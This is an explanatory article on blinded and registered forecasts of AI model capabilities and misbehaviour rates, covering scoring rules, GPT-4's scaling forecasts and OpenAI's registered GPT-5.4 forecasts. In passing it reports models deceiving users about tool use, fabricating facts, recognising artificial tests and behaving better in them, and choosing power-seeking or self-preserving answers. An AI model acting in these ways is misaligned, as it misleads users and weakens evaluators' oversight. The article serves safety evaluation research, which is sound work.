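# Blinded and independent forecasts of what AI models can do and how safely they behave

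## What makes a forecast blinded, registered or independent

AI companies and outside researchers forecast how capable a new model will be and how often it will misbehave once the public uses it. A company may use such a forecast to decide whether to release the model, and a regulator or customer may take it as evidence that the company understands its product. They all assume that the forecaster had not seen the result or adjusted the forecast to fit it. Physicists, medical researchers and psychologists have dealt with this problem for far longer than AI companies, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

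Some of these forecasts concern capabilities, such as a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems, usually with known answers) or the date by which some model will pass a test. Others concern safety properties, meaning the rate at which a model does something its developer does not want. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tracks behaviours such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about the tools the model has used, and reports the rates in incidents per 100,000 replies. Such rates are harder to specify than test scores because they depend on who is talking to the model, what they are talking about, and the grader, which is the person or model that labels each reply as showing the behaviour or not. A forecast of 30 deceptions per 100,000 replies is therefore a forecast of how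 many replies a particular grader will label as deceptive in a particular stream of conversations.

### Blinding, registration and independence

A forecast is outcome-blinded if the forecaster fixed it before seeing the measurements used to score it. A forecast is registered if the forecaster deposited a dated copy with the scoring rule, so that later changes are visible. A forecaster is independent if they neither gain from the result nor control its measurement or publication. Each of these properties can exist without the others, though people often treat them as one.

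A physics experiment of the early 1930s was blinded but neither registered nor independent. Frank Dunnington wanted to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his answer depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. According to Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Dunnington asked his machinist to choose an arbitrary angle around 340 degrees, and he measured that angle accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. Until then he could not steer the result towards a value he liked. The method did not require him to register a plan with anyone, and he ran and published the experiment himself.

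A forecast can be registered without being blinded or independent. Suppose a company's staff read the first three weeks of usage data from their new model, then deposit a forecast for its first month on a public registry. The date is genuine and nobody can secretly alter the text, but the staff already knew most of the answer and were forecasting their own product. A forecast can also be independent without being blinded or registered. Suppose an academic with no tie to the company reads the published misbehaviour rates and devises a formula that would have predicted them. She had no part in the measurements and earns nothing from a good result, but she had already seen the answers, and readers can't tell how many formulas she discarded.

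The usual definition of preregistration in psychology combines registration with blinding. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists its key features as specifying the design and analysis plan in advance, posting the plan in a discoverable repository before observing the outcomes, and reporting all the planned analyses. The requirement to post the plan before observing the outcomes is a blinding condition. A registry's records can show when a plan was posted but usually not what the researchers had already seen, so readers have to take their word for the blinding unless someone else holds the data.

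Independence is not a substitute for blinding. In the physics lecture *Blind Analyses*, Oser (2010) responds to the suggestion that several independent analyses give most of the benefit of blinding. He says they are good for finding errors, but if the first analysis is wrong, the second team may consider its work finished when it gets the same number. He offers some evidence of this from the published histories of four particle properties, in which new measurements lay closer to the average of earlier ones than to the average that physicists eventually reached. The total squared misfit, or chi-squared, should be about 83 if measurements scatter around a value by chance alone. It was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the eventual one, so both fits are poor, but the second is much worse. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) disputes the inference from historical plots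 of this kind, because the large jumps in value coincide with large gains in accuracy. This suggests that measuring techniques changed, not that experimenters followed one another. The plots alone do not settle the dispute, because a shared flaw in an old technique would produce much the same pattern as a shared wish to agree.

The effect of blinding is clearer when the same group repeats its work blind. In the early 1980s, William Fairbank's team levitated superconducting niobium spheres and reported electric charges one third the size of the electron's, which would have been a major discovery. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested adding random numbers, unknown to the team, to the charges until the analysis was over. The team did this with new data, and Oser reports that the fractional charges disappeared.

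### Who has to be blind

The forecaster is the obvious person to blind, and can be blinded fully or partly. For example, engineers who test fire models classify calculations as blind, specified or open according to how much the organisers tell the modellers beforehand. Two other people can spoil a test even when the forecaster is fully blinded.

A grader who knows the forecast and has a stake in it can settle doubtful cases in its favour. Medicine has the best data on this, since many trials depend on an assessor judging whether a patient improved. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled 47 studies that compared trials with and without blinding. In three studies, covering 83 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes, the ratio of the two odds ratios was 0.86 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.92), which means that the unblinded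 assessors made treatments look about 14% better on that scale. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* cites earlier within-trial reviews that put the exaggeration at 27% to 36%, but also a large study called MetaBLIND, which compared different trials and found no apparent effect. Comparisons within a trial deserve more weight, because different trials differ in much besides blinding. It is therefore fairly clear that unblinded assessors favour the treatment, but not by how much.

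To blind an AI grader to a forecast, it is enough to leave the forecast out of its instructions. The people who write and revise those instructions can still bias the count, so Williams and colleagues fix the grader's prompt before release and run the same prompt on real conversations afterwards.

The analyst, who draws conclusions from the labels, can also be blinded. Stanford News (2015) reports that the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis, in which someone modifies the data so that scientists do not know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that this takes at least two parties, a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who settles the method. Roodman describes a very simple disguise used in the KTeV experiment, whose software added a secret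 constant to the fitted value and, at random, flipped its sign. The physicists could see the number move as they changed their methods but could not tell whether it was moving towards the value they expected.

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* argues that blinding can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and prevent the study of unexpected events in the hidden region, and that the problem it is meant to solve may not exist. Oser answers that the best designs hide only the final answer and leave everything else open to inspection, though he grants there may be a trade-off. The objection is somewhat persuasive for AI models, where an unexpected kind of misbehaviour may matter more than the rate of a familiar one.

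Teams also find mistakes after unblinding. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) takes the strict view that a procedure is fully blind only if the collaboration accepts its result without changing any step. Oser would let the team correct a real error if it discloses the original blind answer and labels the corrected one as no longer blind. A dated change to a registered forecast or its analysis plan is an amendment, and its standing depends mostly on whether anyone had seen the outcome when the team filed it. OpenAI amended its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but, by the team's account, before any member had inspected the outcomes, so the forecasts remained blinded, though not all of them were made before release.

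### Prospective and retrospective tests

A prospective test scores a forecast of results not yet measured, while a retrospective test applies a method to results that already exist. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction between prediction and postdiction, and warn that mistaking one for the other reduces the credibility of research findings.

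The mistake is easy to make because even slight tuning can greatly raise the chance of a false result. Oser invents a student, Igor, who has about 2,500 particle events and ten measured quantities for each. Igor knows from theory that he should discard events in which any quantity exceeds roughly 0.9, but not whether 0.88 or 0.92 would be better, so he picks each cut-off within that narrow range to make his signal look strongest. On 1,000 simulated data sets that contained no signal, this procedure raised the chance of a "three sigma" result, a common threshold for taking a signal seriously, from 0.2% to 4.5%. Someone who tests a forecasting method on last year's AI models has similar freedom to choose which conversations to sample, which behaviours to count and how to treat behaviours that never occurred, and each choice may be defensible on its own.

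Holding back part of the old data helps. The researcher develops the method on the other part and applies it once, unchanged, to the held-back data. This is still weaker than a prospective test, because the researcher may already know from publications or colleagues roughly what the held-back data contains.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* disputes the view of Nosek and colleagues, arguing that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference. That seems right, since a method chosen after the fact can still be sound. But a reader who did not see how the method was chosen cannot tell whether it is sound, and nearly every reader of a company's forecast about its own product is in that position.

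### Baselines, calibration and scoring

A forecast can be blinded, registered and independent without showing any skill. To show skill, it has to be more accurate than a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could make. For a new AI model, the natural baseline is "no change from the last model", which is hard to beat when successive models behave alike.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, about 70 should occur. Williams and colleagues use the related term "rate calibration" for how close a predicted rate comes to the actual rate, and treat it as a more ambitious target than predicting the direction of change. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. For example, one who knows that half of all new models pass a certain test, and gives every model a 50% chance, is well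 calibrated but cannot tell which models will pass.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Under such a rule, in the words of *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), "honesty is the best policy". Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Someone who believes in a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the penalty is the square of the distance (the Brier score), the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the honest forecast is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the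 Brier score and the logarithmic score as strictly proper rules.

The logarithmic score for a yes-or-no event is log q if the event happens and log(1-q) if it does not, where q is the stated probability. If the true probability is a, the expected score is a log q + (1-a) log(1-q). Its slope in q, a/q - (1-a)/(1-q), is zero only at q = a. The curve is strictly concave, so only stating the true probability maximizes the expected score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this proof.

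For a misbehaviour rate the events are the individual replies. If a grader finds K incidents in N replies and the forecast rate was p, adding up the logarithmic scores and reversing the sign gives the binomial negative log-likelihood:

-(K log p + (N-K) log(1-p))

Lower is better. This is the negative logarithm of the forecast probability of the observed count, apart from a term that does not depend on p.

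In an invented case, there were 30 incidents in 100,000 replies, and two teams had forecast 20 and 40 per 100,000. With natural logarithms, the forecast of 20 has a loss of 30 × 8.517 + 99,970 × 0.00020002, or about 275.5. The forecast of 40 has a loss of 30 × 7.824 + 99,970 × 0.00040008, or about 274.7, which is slightly better. The gap of 0.8 means that a count of 30 was about 2.2 times as probable under the forecast of 40 as under the forecast of 20, which is weak evidence that one team is better than the other. The ratio error, found by dividing the larger of the forecast and the outcome by the smaller, also favours the forecast of 40, at 1.33 against 1.5. The table adds other forecasts of the same outcome, including a no-change baseline of 28, the assumed rate for the previous model.

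| Forecast per 100,000 | Ratio error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.50 | 275.5 |
| 40 | 1.33 | 274.7 |
| 44 | 1.47 | 275.9 |
| 28 (no change) | 1.07 | 273.4 |
| 30 (exact) | 1.00 | 273.3 |

Both teams score worse than the baseline. The forecast of 44 scores better than the forecast of 20 on ratio error but worse on likelihood. For rare events, the likelihood loss penalizes a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low by the same factor. This matters when choosing a scoring rule if the main worry is that a developer will underestimate harm.

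The two measures also favour different forecasts. A forecaster who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 10 or 40 minimises expected likelihood loss by forecasting the average, 25, but minimises expected ratio error by forecasting 20, which is off by a factor of two either way. Likelihood loss also grows with the number of incidents. Missing by a factor of 1.5 on a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies adds about ten times as much loss as the same miss on one that occurs 30 times, so an average over many behaviours mostly rewards accuracy on the common ones. Ratio error gives every behaviour equal weight, including rare ones, where a handful of incidents can double the rate. Williams and colleagues care most about large multiplicative misses and describe their results mainly in ratios, but they use likelihood loss for their formal tests because it matches the way they sampled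 the replies.

Either measure needs a rule for zero counts. If a team saw no incidents in its trial run and forecast a rate of exactly zero, a single later incident would make its loss infinite. Williams and colleagues add half an incident to the count and one to the number of replies, so zero in 100,000 becomes a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000.

A registration should include the scoring rule as well as the forecast, even when the rule is strictly proper. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that strictly proper rules can rank competing forecasters in different orders when none of them is perfect, and suggests always including the logarithmic score. A team that chose its rule after seeing the results could therefore pick one that ranked it first.

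## Forecasting a model from smaller runs: GPT-4's coding score and later tests

A company that trains a large model usually trains many small ones first. If performance changes smoothly with compute (the calculation used in training), the company can fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the small models' results and extend it to predict the large model's performance before that model exists. OpenAI published an early example of such a forecast with GPT-4 in March 2023.

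### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first was of the model's final loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gives the actual next token a probability of p, the loss on that token is -log p, and the final loss is the average over a large body of text. The text here was OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. The formula was

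L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the training compute and OpenAI estimated a, b and c from small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI describes the small models as using "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4, which apparently means that even the largest used no more than a ten-thousandth. The team made this forecast shortly after the main training run began, without using any partial results. It calls the forecast highly accurate but shows the fit only as a graph.

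The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and used models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

-E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(-k)

Here E is the average over a chosen set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI says it registered this forecast before training finished, using only information available before training started. It gives no date and names no registry, so readers cannot verify the timing independently.

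OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. It does not explain why it chose the third-easiest group for the graph.

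The forecast was also for a different measure from the 67.0% HumanEval score that most readers would look up. It predicted an average of the logarithms of pass rates, which does not determine the average pass rate. For example, two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have an average pass rate of 50%, but averaging the logarithms of those rates and converting back gives 30%.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-4 reversed a downward trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

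The HumanEval forecast was therefore blinded and, on OpenAI's account, registered, but it was not independent. Outsiders could do little to make up for that. One of them forecast GPT-4's properties in February 2023, but *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4* reports that some of the forecasts could not be scored after the release because OpenAI had published too little about the model and its training. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large training runs began. Its registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 instead concern misbehaviour, and the team needed the trained model to make them.

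### Why loss is easier to forecast than a test score

Loss is an average over many tokens, so a small improvement on each token lowers it slightly. But one wrong token can make a whole program fail. Suppose a program has 50 tokens, all of which must be right, and the loss is the same on each. The chance of a correct program is then exp(-50 × loss). In the invented figures below, every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss.

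| Relative compute | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Chance that the program is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 85.2% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 92.3% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 96.1% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% | 60.7% |

The loss falls steadily, but someone who gave the smallest model 100 such problems would probably see no successes and might conclude that the ability was absent. Small errors in the loss forecast also lead to larger errors in the predicted success rate. A forecast of 0.025 instead of 0.02 in the fourth row would put the success rate at 28.7% instead of 36.8%.

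*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives the same kind of curve, exp(-cN^(-α)) for a model of size N, by assuming that the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero at the same rate. Taking minus the logarithm of the success rate turns this curve back into a power law. In the table, the resulting values are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and this regularity is why OpenAI could forecast the logarithm of the pass rate from such small models. The method requires every model to succeed occasionally. The smallest model in the table succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, and on harder problems even a very large number of attempts may produce no successes to fit. The method is therefore of little use for forecasting abilities that small models never show, and some of the abilities that worry safety researchers may be of this kind.

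*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model puts on the wrong options. Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and one wrong answer 28%, while a larger model gives them 35% and 36%. The larger model picks the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one more probability than the smaller model did. To forecast the score, a forecaster would have to predict how the probability of every option changes.

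### Forecasts of other companies' models

OpenAI's method needs a family of small models trained in the same way as the large one, and outsiders rarely have that. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 published models from 21 families instead. Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so a single curve based on compute fits these models badly. The researchers therefore compressed each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks into three numbers, which kept about 97% of the variation between models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these numbers to the score on a harder task.

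Most of their tests were retrospective. For instance, they fitted curves to weaker models and accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, but GPT-4's results were already public. In May 2024 they published fitted curves as forecasts for unreleased models and promised to report the outcome after four months.

By 1 September Ruan and colleagues had collected 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than the models used to fit the curves. The forecasts worked well on four tasks, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, where earlier researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly. On school mathematics problems that the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, Ruan's team says the forecast was "a bit off", though still better than one based on compute.

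This is better evidence than the GPT-4 forecast in some respects, because the curves were public beforehand and the researchers had not built the models. However, the researchers scored their own forecasts. They also needed each new model's scores on the standard benchmarks before they could forecast its score on anything else, so the method can't be used to predict how good next year's models will be.

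To forecast a model's score before its release, a forecaster needs an input that is already available. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used the release date. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, and an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score. In a retrospective test of six methods on 38 models, this method came second, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points on the strongest models. The best method, at 8.2 points, needed benchmark scores that developers do not always publish. The researchers warn that the test covered short periods, some of only two months, so it gave little evidence about longer forecasts.

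In February 2025 they used the fitted curves, rather than a panel's judgement, to forecast scores on three benchmarks in January 2026. The easiest forecast to check is for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. They made a "low-elicitation" forecast for models with a few simple tools and a "high-elicitation" forecast for the best published results. For Cybench, a set of security tasks, the low- and high-elicitation forecasts were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which human experts score 1, they made a single forecast of 0.73.

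The SWE-bench outcomes have to come from several sources. Two trackers, There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* and insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), list the best scores. For scores with simple tools, gu-log's blog post *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reproduces a leaderboard on which every model gets only a command line, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives later scores from a similar set-up.

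| Forecast made in February 2025 | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High elicitation: 87% in January 2026 | 80.9%, reported in November 2025 | There's An AI For That |
| High elicitation: 90% around March 2026 | 93.9% by April 2026 | insidejob |
| Low elicitation: 54% in January 2026 | 76.8% in February 2026 | gu-log |
| Low elicitation: 90% in January 2028 | 97.0% by September 2026 | Vals AI |

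The high-elicitation forecast did fairly well. It was about 6 points too high for January, and gu-log reports that Anthropic could change scores by that much just by changing the size of the virtual machine. When Pimpale and colleagues wrote, the best published set-up using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2%, so a forecast that the score would stay the same would have missed by about 19 points.

The low-elicitation forecast was about 23 points too low, and its date for 90% was at least 16 months too late. Even GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 59.9% with only a command line, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The researchers had called this forecast conservative and warned that models trained to reason at length before answering might exceed it. Several of the top-scoring models in February 2026 were running in a high-reasoning mode, so the forecast may have been too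 low partly because what a "simple" test involves had changed.

Pimpale and colleagues could not have seen these outcomes and did not control the measurements. But they did not specify a leaderboard or a scoring rule, so the accuracy of their forecasts is open to argument. The 93.9% is the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which was not generally available in April 2026. Among the models that There's An AI For That lists, the best score that month was 87.6%. The forecast of 90% therefore looks about right or too early, depending on whether a restricted model counts.

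### Forecasting when a capability will appear

Partway through a training run, a developer may also want to know when the model will acquire a particular ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and A appears again, a model with this ability predicts B. Induction builds on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which looks back one token.

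Howe used one consumer graphics card to train 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random seeds. He found that the previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

He then fixed the rule that induction will appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the head's score reaches 0.10. For the first blind test, he trained ten wider models on text with less repetition. Induction appeared within the window in all ten, and seven were needed to pass. For the second, he changed the artificial language, and induction appeared within the window in nine of ten models. Neither test produced a false alarm on the control runs, in which induction could not develop. The forecasts also had some skill. A published formula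 based on training settings predicts the same time for every run with those settings, but in the original 30 runs induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a spread almost six times as wide as Howe's window.

The fixed window failed when training speed changed. When Howe halved either the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) or the batch size (the amount of text per step), the gap between the alarm and induction more than doubled. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm came at about 84% of the time to induction. He set a new rule, that induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it held in all five runs of a third blind test. This test was easier to pass, because after an alarm at step 5,000, for example, the new window is 1,250 steps wide, compared with 300 under the old rule.

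Howe reports that several of his registered predictions failed. He expected the previous-token head to form even in control models whose training text contained no repetition, but it did not. He had planned to compare how well the head and training loss each ranked the runs, and they tied. An earlier part of the project studied grokking, in which a model suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. A probe that had seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps ahead raised false alarms on new runs.

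He also built a language in which the head was useful for something other than induction. As he had predicted, the original alarm went off in all ten control runs, where induction could not appear. Requiring a behavioural sign of induction in addition to the head's score removed the false alarms.

The long list of failures makes selective reporting less likely, but the registration is weaker than one held by a third party, because Howe recorded his plans as dated changes in his own public code repository. As with most registrations, readers also have to trust that he had not already seen the results. Nothing suggests that he had, and someone else could repeat the study cheaply.

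It is much less clear that the method would work on a commercial model. Howe calibrated it on 30 runs and checked it against models he had deliberately prevented from learning the ability, whereas a developer usually trains its largest model once. He also knew which component to watch, but nobody has identified such a component for most dangerous capabilities.

### Rare failures at deployment scale

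The forecasts so far concern abilities that a model will have. A developer with a finished model must also extrapolate from the few thousand queries in its tests to the billions that users may send. Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, gives little evidence about failures too rare to appear in the replay. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast such failures from tests in which they had not yet occurred.

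Their method starts from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model refuses once may still produce a harmful answer in one attempt out of 1,000, and they call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. It rises with n, since a larger collection of queries will usually contain a more dangerous worst one. They found that it roughly follows

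-log Q(n) = An^(-r)

where A and r are positive constants. This makes log(-log Q(n)) a straight line in log n, and they fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, which says that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern known as Gumbel, which gives the straight line.

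Suppose, using the numbers from the coding example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1.8%. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has halved, from about 8 to about 4. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, the worst query in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 37%, far higher than any query in the test.

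To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate simulated deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries, though they drew these repeatedly from the same pool.

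The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average they were off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so an error of that size often made no practical difference. The direction of the errors matters more to a developer worried about false reassurance. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

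Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tested whether different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Its advantage shrank in the cases that mattered most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

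These forecasts were all retrospective. Jones and colleagues did not use the deployment queries to fit each line, but they generated those queries, designed the method and scored it themselves, and they registered nothing beforehand. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and did not test what happens when the two differ, as they would if users changed their requests after each refusal until one worked.

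## OpenAI's registered forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour

In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways when the public used it in ChatGPT. They registered the forecasts and the scoring rule with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and later published the results. Their task was easier than that of Jones and colleagues, who tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test, because the misbehaviour they forecast was common enough to count.

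Their method, deployment simulation, grew out of OpenAI's research on "production evaluations", published in December 2025, which also tested new models on real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, says the earlier evaluations could be used to predict whether a behaviour would become far more common. For GPT-5.4, the team tried to forecast how often behaviours would occur.

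### How deployment simulation works

The team draws user messages at random from conversations with the current model, here GPT-5.2. It removes everything after each message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and then asked whether it had checked the train times, the team would keep both messages and the first reply, and GPT-5.4 would answer the second message afresh. The simulation stops after one reply because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

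Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour the team is not yet tracking. The team adds any important ones to its list, freezes the grader's instructions for each behaviour and runs the grader on the replies. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of replies that the grader labels as showing it. After the release, the team runs the same grader on a sample of the new model's real replies and compares the resulting rate with the forecast.

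Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the conversations. To judge misaligned actions, such as lying about the use of a tool, it read the tested model's private reasoning as well as its reply. Because the same grader was used for both the forecast and the outcome, its consistent errors largely cancel out. A grader that missed half of all deceptive replies would halve both rates, and the forecast would look just as accurate. The study therefore tests whether simulated and real conversations produce the same labels, not whether those labels are right.

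Models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them, which is one reason to use real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

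The conversations do not represent all use of OpenAI's models. The team included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Enterprise customers, API users, users of the coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. About 1.3 million conversations remained, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### The three hypotheses

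The outcome was the rate of each behaviour from 7 to 21 days after release. The team registered three hypotheses about it:

- H1: the simulation's forecasts are more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2.
- H2: they are more accurate than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved.
- H3: no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in about 0.003% of replies or more.

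OpenAI already used Challenging Prompts in its system cards, but it chose them for their difficulty, so the failure rate on them is far higher than in ordinary use. To turn that rate into a forecast, the team fitted a line for each behaviour, relating the logarithm of the failure rate on the prompts to the logarithm of the rate in real use. Each line had three data points, one for each earlier model. The team could do this only for nine kinds of disallowed content, so H2 covers just those, while H1 covers all 20 behaviours.

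For H1 and H2, the team scored each forecast by its likelihood loss per reply, then averaged the difference in loss between the two forecasting methods across behaviours. If neither method were better, each behaviour's difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so the team recalculated the average for every possible combination of signs, 512 for H2 and 1,048,576 for H1. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average. This treats the behaviours as independent, although one flaw in the simulation could distort several of them.

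### The filings and the corrections

Williams and colleagues say they made their first filing on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. But Vice's *Everything We Know About OpenAI’s New GPT-5.4 Thinking Model* (2026) dates the release to 5 March, and TestingCatalog (2026) quotes an OpenAI post from that day saying the model was "rolling out now in ChatGPT". The team's measurement window, 12 to 26 March, also implies a release on 5 March. A difference in time zones might explain the discrepancy. It hardly affects the blinding, because the measurements covered a period that began six days after the filing.

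The amendment matters more. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic, in ways it does not describe, and filed the amendment with new forecasts on 20 April. It did not change the behaviours, the measurement window, the hypotheses, the scoring rule or the statistical tests. The team says none of its members looked at the outcomes until 21 April. But the window had closed 25 days before the amendment, and the data belonged to the team's employer, so readers have to take the team's word that the forecasts were blinded.

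After looking at the outcomes, the team found two errors in the baselines. One was in the code that turned Challenging Prompts results into forecasts, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. The team had also miscopied the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The table gives the results at each stage, with the number of behaviours on which the simulation had the lower loss.

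| Stage | H1: better than "no change" | H2: better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First filing, 6 March | p = 0.64 (11 of 20) | p = 0.13 (7 of 9) |
| Amended forecasts, 20 April | p = 0.20 (12 of 20) | p = 0.006 (8 of 9) |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | p = 0.66 (11 of 20) | p = 0.047 (6 of 9) |

The evidence did not support H1 at any stage. In the first and third rows, the simulation's average loss was slightly worse than the no-change forecast's. The improvement in the second row came from the copying mistake. Recalculating the loss from the published rates shows that correcting this one number accounts for almost all of the change between the second and third rows.

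H2 did better, with a final p-value of 0.047, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. A p-value has its usual meaning only if the researchers would have done the same analysis whatever the data showed. If the outcomes had looked different, the team might have searched less hard for errors or found other ones. Both corrections counted against the team's own method, which makes deliberate bias unlikely. The blinded p-value of 0.006 is also flawed, because it comes from a comparison with the faulty baseline. If only the first filing counts, neither hypothesis has a significant result.

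Even a clean result for H2 would have been a modest achievement, because OpenAI did not design Challenging Prompts to estimate rates. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. None of the three earlier models had failed any of the extremism prompts, so there was essentially no data for fitting the extremism line. These two behaviours account for about 60% of the simulation's total advantage.

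Williams and colleagues published versions of their paper in June and July 2026. The July version has the same results and mainly corrects wording and typing errors.

### The estimates OpenAI published at release

The system card of 5 March contains an earlier set of forecasts, which could not be changed once published. To make them, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.2 conversations with GPT-5.4 and estimated the rates of 11 kinds of disallowed content. The card gives the percentage of acceptable replies, so its figure of 99.9534% for harassment means 46.6 incidents per 100,000 replies.

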